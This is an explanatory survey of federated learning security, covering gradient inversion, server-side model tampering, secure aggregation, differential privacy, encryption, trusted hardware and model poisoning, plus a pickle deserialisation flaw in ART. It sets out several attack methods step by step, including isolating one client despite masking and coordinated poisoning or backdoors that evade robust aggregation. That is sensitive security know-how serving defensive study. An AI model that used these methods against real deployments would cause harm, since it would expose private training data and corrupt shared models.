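A gradient may not contain enough information to identify the images it was computed from. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces the same gradient. ResNet-18, a small image model, has about 11.7 million parameters, so the gradient alone can't determine every pixel in a batch of 78 or more 224-by-224 colour images. In practice, attacks fail on much smaller batches.

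An attacker can fill in missing information with a generator, a model that produces realistic images, and search only among its outputs. The results look better, but Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that attacks with a fixed generator recover only images of a similar kind, not the originals. A convincing face from such an attack may therefore not belong to anyone in the data.

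### Servers that alter the model

A server can make clients' gradients far more revealing by altering the model before sending it out than by only observing the gradients that ordinary training produces.

The Robbing the Fed attack adds a linear layer at the front of the network. Each output of this layer switches on for images above a brightness cutoff. If one output has a cutoff of 0.40 and the next has a cutoff of 0.41, subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the contribution of images with brightness between the two. If there is only one such image, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it. With enough cutoffs, this works on large batches.

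Other attacks change only the parameters. In the Fishing attack, the server lowers the model's confidence in a chosen class so that examples of that class dominate the gradient. *ARES* (2026) also recovers data from large batches without changing the architecture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted mainly the biases of the first layer and recovered 98% of the images in ImageNet batches of 300, compared with 12% when the server only observed.

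Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect them, and advise clients to check each model they receive. An extra layer is easy to spot, but altered parameters are harder to recognise because parameters change every round anyway. The check also protects only the clients that run it.

### Whether the attacks work on realistic training

Gradient matching is much harder when a client takes several local steps, because the server receives only their combined effect. Du and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look, and counted reconstructions above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For clients with four CIFAR-10 images each, the score was 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. An attack that used a generator still worked after two steps but failed after four. A hospital that takes 400 steps would be far harder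 to attack.

Extra local steps hinder some newer attacks less. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on vision transformers that clients fine-tuned with LoRA. Each client had 16 CIFAR-10 images and took between two and eight steps. Most attacks did worse than with a single step, but one that used a generator improved as the number of steps grew. This weakens the case for treating local steps as a defence, although eight steps on 16 tiny images is far from a hospital's workload.

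Trained models also leak less than new ones. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked mainly in the early rounds. For VGG-11, it stopped working after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues explain that different images produce more similar gradients once a model is well trained, so it is harder to tell which image produced a given gradient. This doesn't protect the early rounds, since a server can store those updates and attack them later.

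The network's design also matters. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier attacks were impractical against clients that update batch normalisation statistics, which many image models use to rescale their internal values. They then built an attack that worked against such clients.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent test of what a server can reconstruct just by observing updates. The attacker tried to reconstruct a single image from its correct label and the gradient from one training step. Of five modern ImageNet models, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. Small design choices had large effects. A version of ResNet-18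 that normalises values before each convolution leaked recognisable CIFAR-10 images, while a version of the same size that normalises them afterwards did not.

They also found that such tests can give false reassurance. With a small object detector, YOLOv8-nano, the attack failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic because the differences it had to follow were too small. In 64-bit arithmetic it recovered faint shapes, but only when the client ran the model in a mode that developers don't normally use for training. As with gradient masking, an attack may fail because of a numerical fault rather than because the model is safe.

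Their results are limited because they tested only one target image per setting and excluded attacks that use generators or other learned knowledge of the data. They warn that common medical imaging models, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but their attack code is public.

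Simple changes to the update can stop some attacks. In tests by Du and colleagues with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, rounding each value in the update to one of four levels blocked reconstruction and reduced accuracy by at most five percentage points. Clipping the update had almost no effect on the attacks. Rounding has been shown to work only against the attacks they tried, so it is no substitute for differential privacy.

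The evidence is less reassuring for tabular data than for images. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the updates might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Neural networks for tabular data often begin with a linear layer, the one case where a server that sees the updates can recover records exactly. If the providers had used such a network and sent single-step gradients from small batches, the regulator's concern would have been well founded. No one has demonstrated the exact attack on updates from hundreds of local steps or proved it impossible.

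## Secure aggregation and encrypted computation

Gradient inversion works best when the server can see an individual client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol, which was designed for phones.

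### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 7. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 4, and B and C share 6.

- A sends 3 + 10 + 4 = 17.
- B sends 5 − 10 + 6 = 1.
- C sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3.

The server adds 17, 1 and −3 to get 15. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so this total equals the sum of the original values, and the server learns nothing else.

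The protection depends on the other clients keeping their values secret. If B and C tell the server their values, the server can subtract 5 and 7 from the sum of 15 to get A's value, 3. No masking scheme can prevent this, because the server needs only those two values and the sum it is meant to learn.

With ordinary arithmetic, the messages would reveal a little about the clients' values. If masks ranged from −10 to 10, a client that sent a very large number would probably hold a large value. The protocol therefore uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 100, C's −3 becomes 97, and the total, 17 + 1 + 97 = 115, wraps around to 15. If each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever the client's value. The modulus must be larger than the largest possible sum. With a modulus of 10, the server would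 read 15 as 5.

An update is a long list of fractions, so each client first limits them to a fixed range and rounds them to whole numbers. Adding up 16-bit numbers from 1,024 clients takes 26 bits per number, which accounts for most of the extra communication. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with that many clients and about a million numbers per update, each client would transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unprotected.

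Each mask must be as long as the update, so sending masks between every pair of clients would be impractical. Instead, each pair agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. To agree on the seed, each client publishes one key, keeps another private, and combines its private key with the other client's public one. The server relays the public keys but can't compute the seed from them.

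### Clients that drop out

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server receives only 17 and 1. These add up to 18, but A's and B's actual values add up to 8. The extra 10 comes from the masks 4 and 6, which C's message would have cancelled.

Secret sharing solves this problem. Before sending its update, each client splits its private key into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

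With a threshold of t = 2, a client can hide a secret of 20 as the value at x = 0 of a randomly chosen line, such as 20 + 3x. The shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 23, 26 and 29. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share is consistent with any secret. Larger thresholds use curves instead of lines, and real implementations use modular arithmetic.

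When C drops out, the other clients send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds C's masks and removes them from the sum. But if C was only slow, its message of −3 may arrive afterwards, and the server can then compute −3 + 4 + 6 = 7. A malicious server could do the same by falsely claiming that C had dropped out.

To prevent this, each client adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, and gives the other clients shares of that mask's seed. The others later reveal shares of a client's private key if it dropped out, or shares of its extra seed if it finished. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client, so one layer of masking always remains on that client's message.

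Dropouts greatly increase the server's work because it has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with each remaining client. In a single-threaded prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server's computation took 4.9 seconds when nobody dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. Some later protocols reduce the work by having each client share masks with only some of the others.

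### How many clients must be honest

A malicious server can tell some clients that client C dropped out and others that it finished, to try to collect both kinds of share. The protocol therefore makes clients sign the list of survivors they received. Clients reveal shares only after seeing at least t signatures on the same list.

Suppose 33 of 100 clients collude with a server that is trying to get two conflicting lists accepted. The 67 honest clients sign one list each and the colluders sign both, so the server gets 67 + 2 × 33 = 133 signatures. If each list needs t signatures, the server needs 2t. A threshold of t = 67 requires 134 signatures, so the attack fails by one. Any sum the server obtains also includes at least 67 clients, of whom at least 34 are honest. The general condition is 2t > n + c for n clients and c colluders. If no client colludes, a threshold just above half the clients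 is enough.

Raising the threshold t reduces the number of clients that can drop out, because the round fails if fewer than t remain. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, at most 33 can drop out.

These protections assume that the other clients are real. Bonawitz and colleagues rely on a registry of public keys, because without one the server could invent all the other clients, collect all of the real client's shares and unmask its update. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) makes the server commit to the list of keys in a way that each client can check, so the server can't swap keys later, but the protocol still assumes that the initial registration was honest.

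### What the sum reveals

The protocol's security proof shows that the server learns only the sum, but it doesn't limit what the sum reveals about one client. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving the server two candidate updates and asking which one a client had submitted. The other clients' updates acted as noise that hid the answer.

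The server simulated the training to learn what the other updates usually looked like, then checked which candidate fitted the sum better. For a model with 210 parameters that predicted income from census data, both error rates could be as low as about 0.5%. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference, and a larger model that recognized handwritten digits leaked more.

Each parameter gives the server another piece of evidence, and a model usually has far more parameters than clients. Let Δ be the distance between the two candidates, relative to the spread of the other clients' total. For the candidates that are easiest to tell apart, Ngo and colleagues estimate that

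Δ ≥ 2√(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. With 10 million parameters and 1,000 other clients, Δ is at least 200, and the server would almost never guess wrong. To bring this minimum down to 1, at which the server would guess correctly about 69% of the time, the round would need 40 million other clients.

This is a worst-case test, like a privacy audit. The server only had to choose between two candidates it already had, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown photograph from a sum. The test still shows that secure aggregation without added noise gives no useful differential privacy guarantee.

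Sums from several rounds can reveal more than a single sum. Suppose A, B and C contribute a total of 15 in one round, and A and B contribute a total of 8 in the next. If A's and B's updates stayed the same, the server can infer that C contributed 7. Real updates change from round to round, so published attacks of this kind need many rounds or special conditions.

Hiding the source of an update is still useful. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a group of pharmaceutical companies in which a dishonest member might learn that another company had trained on a particular compound. As long as every company takes part in every round, the dishonest member can't tell which company it was.

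### How a malicious server isolates one client

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the server still chooses the model that clients use to compute their updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) exploited this in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the real model to its target and an altered one to everyone else. In the altered model, one layer's outputs are always negative, so the ReLU that follows outputs only zeros and the gradients vanish. If A and B send masked zeros and the target, C, sends a masked 7, the sum is 7, which is C's update. The attack works with any number of clients and doesn't interfere with the masking protocol.

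Clients could counter this by refusing to send an update that is all zeros. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a stealthier version that uses only two parameters. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that the gradients of these parameters are nonzero only if a chosen image is in the batch. In the other clients' copies, the same two gradients are always zero, and the model otherwise behaves almost normally. The server reads the two values from the sum and learns whether the target has the image. In tests on small photographs, the attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images. Most errors were false alarms from similar-looking images.

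As a stronger countermeasure, clients can sign a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model they received and compare it with the other clients' hashes before sending anything. This adds a round of messages and needs a trustworthy key registry. Clients could also compute each mask from both the model and the seed, so that the masks cancel only if everyone received the same model. Neither method stops a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone.

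The server can also fill the round with fake clients. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) simulated rounds of 50 clients with 20 images each. The fake clients sent zeros, and the server altered the model to make images easier to extract. The table shows the share of the target's images that the server could separate from the rest.

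| Real clients, including the target | Images the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 0% |

The extracted images were noisy because the target had added noise for privacy. The server could reduce the noise by averaging several copies of the same image from different parts of the gradient.

Fake clients are a practical threat. Google researchers added 189 simulated devices to the live training of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, to test whether the model would memorise phrases planted in their data. Hospitals that know one another can check the list of participants, but a phone's owner can't tell whether the other phones are real. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves.

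Dividing the work among several servers limits the power of any one server. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. *Armadillo* (2025) argues that organisations usually run a single server and can rarely keep several of their own truly separate. It uses one server and focuses on malicious clients, whose updates are hard to filter when nobody can see them.

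### Where to add noise

Differential privacy limits what the sum reveals, but it requires someone to add noise. Suppose the sum of 100 client updates needs noise with standard deviation s. The standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so each client needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only s/10. If each adds the full s, the total is 10s.

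| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum | Whom a user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server (central) | s | The server, to add the noise and not misuse the exact sum |
| All clients jointly (distributed) | s | Enough other clients, to be real and add their share |
| Each client separately (local) | 10s | Nobody else |

Google has used central noise with secure aggregation for Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) assumes that the server follows the protocol but may look at whatever it receives. Local noise protects users even from a malicious server, but it usually makes the model much less accurate.

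Distributed noise aims to match the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted server. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) showed how to combine it with modular sums. Each client clips its update, rounds it randomly and adds whole-number noise. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so the rounded value is correct on average. Finer rounding loses less detail but produces larger whole numbers, which are more likely to exceed the modulus and wrap around.

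In tests on handwriting and Stack Overflow posts, the method performed nearly as well as adding noise centrally when it used 16 bits per number. With 12 bits, most of the models that predicted a post's tags failed to train.

The guarantee depends on how many clients are trustworthy. If only 25 of the 100 clients add their share of the noise, the total noise falls from s to s/2 and the privacy loss roughly doubles. If all the other clients in a round are fake, the target is protected only by its own noise of s/10.

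The reported ε also holds only if the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each round. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an analyst who receives the results doesn't know this, but the server usually does because it contacts the clients. The guarantee against the server is therefore weaker than the published figure.

Several servers can also produce the noise together. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold shares of the updates and of the noise, and compare hashes of the new model to detect tampering.

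### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers that it can't read. In the Paillier scheme, which FATE uses, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

E(3) × E(5) = E(8).

The server can add up the clients' encrypted updates and return the encrypted total to them. This hides the updates from the server but not from anyone with the private key. If all the clients share one private key, one dishonest client can help the server decrypt everyone's updates. Threshold encryption avoids this by splitting the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt anything.

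With a common key size of 2,048 bits, each Paillier ciphertext takes 4,096 bits, so encrypting 32-bit numbers one at a time makes an update 128 times larger. Chengliang Zhang and colleagues reduced this expansion in 2020 with BatchCrypt, an extension for FATE that packs many rounded numbers into each ciphertext. It made encrypted training 23 to 93 times faster and cut communication by a factor of 66 to 101.

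Fully homomorphic encryption supports multiplication as well as addition, so a server can run a whole model on encrypted input. A patient could send an encrypted record and receive an encrypted diagnosis that only the patient can read. But the calculations are slow. In 2016, Microsoft's CryptoNets took about 250 seconds to classify a batch of 4,096 encrypted handwritten digits, and a single digit took just as long. Newer schemes and hardware are faster, but encrypted inference still takes far more computing time than ordinary inference.

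Zama's Concrete ML rounds the values in scikit-learn and PyTorch models to small whole numbers, then converts the models to run on encrypted data. OpenFHE is a lower-level C++ library for developers who want to choose the encryption scheme themselves. Both were under active development in 2025. Zama's licence then allowed free use for research but required a commercial agreement for products.

### Multi-party computation

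Multi-party computation splits each number among several servers so that no single server can read it. With a modulus of 100, A can split 3 into 40 and 63, B can split 5 into 90 and 15, and C can split 7 into 25 and 82. One server adds 40, 90 and 25 to get 155, which wraps around to 55. The other adds 63, 15 and 82 to get 160, which wraps around to 60. Adding 55 and 60 gives 115, which wraps around to 15, the sum of 3, 5 and 7.

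Each server sees only random-looking numbers, but two servers that collude can recover every value. Addition is fast because each server works alone, but multiplication usually requires the servers to exchange messages, so the network often limits the speed. In 2023, researchers at Ant Group and their colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model this way on SecretFlow's computing engine, taking about five minutes to generate one token.

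Ant Group's SecretFlow also includes tools for federated learning and was still receiving updates in 2025. Meta's CrypTen lets developers write multi-party computations in a style close to PyTorch. Its documentation describes it as a research tool that is not ready for production. CrypTen also assumes that every party follows the protocol.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, a process called attestation. A client checks the signature and sends its data only if the program is one it accepts.

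NVIDIA lists AMD and Intel processors and its own H100 and Blackwell GPUs as supported hardware for FLARE. A FLARE server can combine updates inside the hardware's protected area, which hides them from the server's operator. The server program can still read each update, so it can reject suspicious ones and add central noise. Clients can check the code that adds this noise, so they don't have to trust the operator to add it.

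The calculations run on ordinary numbers, so the protection adds little overhead. In 2024 tests of language models on an H100, it typically slowed inference by less than 10%, and by almost nothing for the largest models.

The weakness of trusted execution environments is that users have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 and worked on recent Intel and AMD servers. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected, so that a client would send its data to a server whose operator can read it.

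Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but the operator that the hardware is supposed to protect against often has physical access to the machine.

Several large companies nevertheless use attested servers in production. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, and publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute followed in 2025. Google has also used trusted hardware to find new words for Gboard, with differential privacy to limit what the word list reveals about any one user.

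## Malicious participants and robust aggregation

Secure aggregation protects honest clients from a curious server, but it does not stop dishonest clients from corrupting the shared model. A client can train on false data, or skip training and send arbitrary values, and federated averaging will still include its update in the model.

An untargeted attack, also called a Byzantine attack, is meant to ruin the model for everyone. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs with a trigger the attacker chose. If several banks train a fraud detector together, an untargeted attack might make it miss fraud of every kind, while a backdoor might make it approve any payment with a certain reference number. Backdoors are harder to notice because accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes.

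Attackers also differ in how much they control. In data poisoning, the attacker mislabels a client's training data and lets the client train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself, which allows far more damage but requires control of the software on the client's device.

### The rules that frameworks ship

Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 20.8, so a single client has overwhelmed the other four. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits this influence:

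- **Coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter, here 1.0.
- **Trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of about 1.03.
- **Krum** compares whole updates. With n clients, of which it expects f to be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. With f = 1, each update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update of 100 scores about 19,600, so the result is 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.
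- **Norm clipping** shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit, then takes the mean. With a limit of 2, the 100 becomes 2 and the mean is 1.2.

Flower's *strategy* page lists classes for the first three rules, and Flower's differential privacy wrappers include clipping. OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function* gives a weighted average as the default and the median as an option. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated platforms and simulators, only three of which include a robust rule.

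According to Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), the defaults are zero malicious clients and one update kept, so a developer who doesn't change them gets plain Krum with f = 0. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send 100. With f = 2, Krum picks 1.0. With f = 0, every honest client's score includes its distance to an attacker, so Krum picks 1.1, the honest value closest to 100.

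Flower also offers clipping on either the client or the server. Only server-side clipping helps against malicious clients, since a client that controls its own software can skip clipping.

Some robust aggregation rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues compared aggregation rules in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), using CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it discards every update but one.

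### Why the rules fail

These rules work well against an update of 100, but a careful attacker sends values that look normal. In the "little is enough" attack, the attacker estimates the average and spread of the honest updates, then moves each parameter by a small multiple of that spread.

Suppose eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two attackers both send 0.75. The honest average is 1.0. With the attackers included, the plain average and the median are both 0.95, while a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end is 0.925. Trimming makes the result worse than plain averaging because it removes the two highest honest values but only one of the attackers' values.

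A shift of this size matters little in one round, but it can add up. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out. In one of them, more than 35% of parameters switched direction between consecutive rounds. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for every parameter at the start and keeps pushing that way. If the shared model stops drifting in the chosen direction, which suggests that a defence is filtering the updates, PoisonedFL sends smaller ones.

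The server could look for clients whose updates keep the same signs round after round. Xie and colleagues tested this defense and evaded it by randomly flipping a small share of the signs in each round.

Differences between honest clients cause a separate problem. Suppose seven general hospitals send 1.0 for a parameter and three children's hospitals send 3.0. The median is 1.0, so the children's hospitals have no influence on it, and the model may work badly for their patients. These differences also help attackers. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that the more honest updates differ, the harder it is to identify a malicious one.

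One remedy is to make the updates more alike before applying the rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a research library for testing robust rules against simulated attacks, includes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. This reduces the spread, but it also blurs whatever was distinctive about the children's hospitals' updates.

Several of these rules have a proven limit on how far malicious clients can move the model's parameters. Krum's inventors proved one for up to f malicious clients, and *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, gave the first for Multi-Krum, which developers had long preferred even though it had no such proof. But Xie and colleagues point out that even a small change in the parameters can cause many errors. The proofs also make assumptions about the clients' data that are often false.

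### An attack without coordination

Most strong attacks require the malicious clients to share information in every round. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests whether they can attack without sharing information. Each malicious client computes an honest update from its own data, then adds a push in the opposite direction. It keeps the size of the push near the top of the range by which the shared model has been changing between rounds. The clients never communicate and don't know which aggregation rule the server uses, but their pushes still reinforce one another because honest updates tend to point in similar directions, and so do their opposites.

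In the CIFAR-10 test, 50 clients took part in every round, and ten (20%) were malicious. The table shows average accuracy over the last tenth of training. For PoisonedFL, the malicious clients were fake ones the attacker had added.

| Rule | No attack | XFED | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Median | 82.4% | 56.3% | 44.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
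| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 71.4% | 74.1% |

With ten image categories, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The clients had similar data, which should have made the malicious updates easier to spot, yet XFED still reduced accuracy by between 22 and 51 percentage points under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. PoisonedFL reduced accuracy more than XFED did under the median but very little under Multi-Krum, so the best aggregation rule depends on the attack.

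FLTrust held up best. The server computes an update from its own small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. Mouri and colleagues object that this breaks the principle that the server holds no client data. A server could use public data instead, but *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which concerns banks and hospitals, notes that a clean dataset is not always realistic in regulated settings.

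### Whether poisoning works in production

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that such experiments assume far too many malicious clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 20% malicious clients would mean 200 million phones. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap phone, buying that many would cost $5 billion. An attacker who could hijack that many phones would make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% malicious clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

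They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. At these realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost no accuracy and norm clipping lost less than five points. They conclude that norm clipping is enough for production. It also needs much less computation than Krum, which would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients.

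Their evidence for plain averaging is weaker. At 0.01%, model poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of shopping records. Each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well and then collapsed would still score well. A server could go back to the best version only if it tested every version instead of just keeping the last one.

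Small rounds also helped because they were less likely to include a malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 includes one about 0.5% of the time, but a round of 5,000 includes one 39% of the time. The study mentions production rounds as large as 5,000. Under plain averaging, a single enormous update can destroy the model. The study therefore makes a good case for norm clipping, but not for going without a defence.

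Much of the dispute is about how easily an attacker can add clients. Xie and colleagues note that a laptop can imitate many phones with Android emulators, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider keeps fake clients out. A Flower server with default settings doesn't meet that assumption because it lets any client join. Selecting clients at random doesn't help if a large share of all clients is malicious. Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, with 1% taking part in each round. Accuracy still fell by 14 to 21 points under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

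In a project with ten hospitals, a single compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely there, because the attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run network throughout training, or a hospital would have to break its contract. In their tests with institutions as clients, data poisoning had no effect, even with plain averaging.

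Chen and colleagues retested backdoors in 2026 under conditions between these extremes. They used plain averaging with 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random for each round. The clients differed in data, computing power and connections. Earlier tests often guaranteed the attackers a place in every round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of getting at least four of the ten places in a round.

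In the retest, six backdoor attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong in idealised tests became much less reliable. On hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs kept working, while three others mostly failed. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at a certain share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which would have exposed the attack. On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often. These results support the view that research overstates the risk, but they also show that backdoors can work with few malicious clients when the server has no defence. The retest gives no results for untargeted attacks, so it doesn't settle the argument about those.

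### The conflict with secure aggregation

The median, trimmed mean and Krum all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the first example, the server would receive only the total, 104, and could not determine whether one client had sent 100 or all five had sent about 21. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang) describes existing defences as incompatible with secure aggregation for this reason.

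Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secagg_workflow* (2025) passes only the combined parameters to the aggregation strategy, so Krum has no individual client updates to compare. Each client also claims a number of examples, up to a default maximum of 1,000, and masks that number from the server. A malicious client that claims 1,000 examples gets as much weight as 50 honest clients with 20 each.

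Norm clipping is the easiest rule to combine with secure aggregation because it treats each update separately. Clients must clip their updates before masking them, so the server needs evidence that they did. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this by showing that a hidden number lies within a range without revealing the number. For example, to prove that a value is between 0 and 15, a client can commit to four hidden binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and prove that together they represent the value in its update.

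Proving the size of an update takes more work as the model grows. For a million parameters of 16 bits each, the client has to prove statements about 16 million bits. Newer methods make the proofs much shorter, but the client still has to do work for every parameter, which is a lot for a phone. The proof also covers only the size of the update, so a coordinated attack that uses small updates passes.

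An option with less overhead is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. With 100 clients in ten groups, each update is hidden among ten instead of 100. One attacker can corrupt its group's average, so six attackers in six different groups are enough to control the median.

The server can instead apply a robust aggregation rule inside trusted hardware, which hides the updates from the server's operator but requires the clients to trust the chip. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* runs Krum, trimmed mean and the median this way.

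## Security flaws and upkeep of the libraries themselves

A bug in one of these libraries can give an attacker control of the machine running it. The attacker can then copy the training data or replace the model directly, without needing adversarial examples or gradient inversion.

### Why loading a file can run an attacker's code

A program holds a trained model in memory as a set of connected objects. To save the model or send it over a network, the program serialises it, converting the objects into a sequence of bytes. Deserialisation turns the bytes back into objects.

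Python's built-in tool for both jobs is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call Python functions. Normally the functions only create objects, such as an empty list, but an attacker who writes the file can choose one that deletes data or sends passwords to another computer. Python runs that function while loading the file, before the developer has used the model. Security engineers call this unsafe deserialisation.

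A model's parameters are numbers, so a file needs little more than their names, shapes and values. The safetensors format stores only these. Loading a safetensors file doesn't call functions chosen by an attacker, though the model it contains can still have a backdoor. PyTorch's torch.load uses pickle, but its weights_only setting restricts loading to parameters and a few simple kinds of object.

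Research code is prone to this flaw because pickle saves almost any object with one line, and safer formats take more work. *Pickle-Free Model format*, from MLflow, a project that makes software for storing and tracking models, warns PyTorch users that they will have to supply an example input once MLflow switches away from pickle. A researcher who loads only their own files loses nothing by using pickle, but the same code becomes dangerous if someone later puts it into a shared system that loads other people's files and nobody reconsiders the use of pickle.

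Safety settings can also fail. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has a safe mode meant to block code hidden in model files. GCVE's *RHSA-2025:22759* describes a flaw that made Keras ignore this mode for an older file format.

Robustness toolkits need more care with security than most machine-learning software because a security team may use one to examine a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. The team has to load the model file before testing it.

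### The ART flaws of May 2026

On 12 May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published three flaws that affect ART up to version 1.20.1. The flaws are in an optional component that runs a robustness test as a step in Kubeflow, which is software that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of automated steps, called a pipeline, on a group of machines.

NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) reports that the component loads models by calling torch.load without the weights_only setting. An attacker who can replace the model file, or change which file the pipeline loads, can therefore run code on the machine that performs the test. PyTorch made weights_only the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, so the flaw should matter mainly with older versions.

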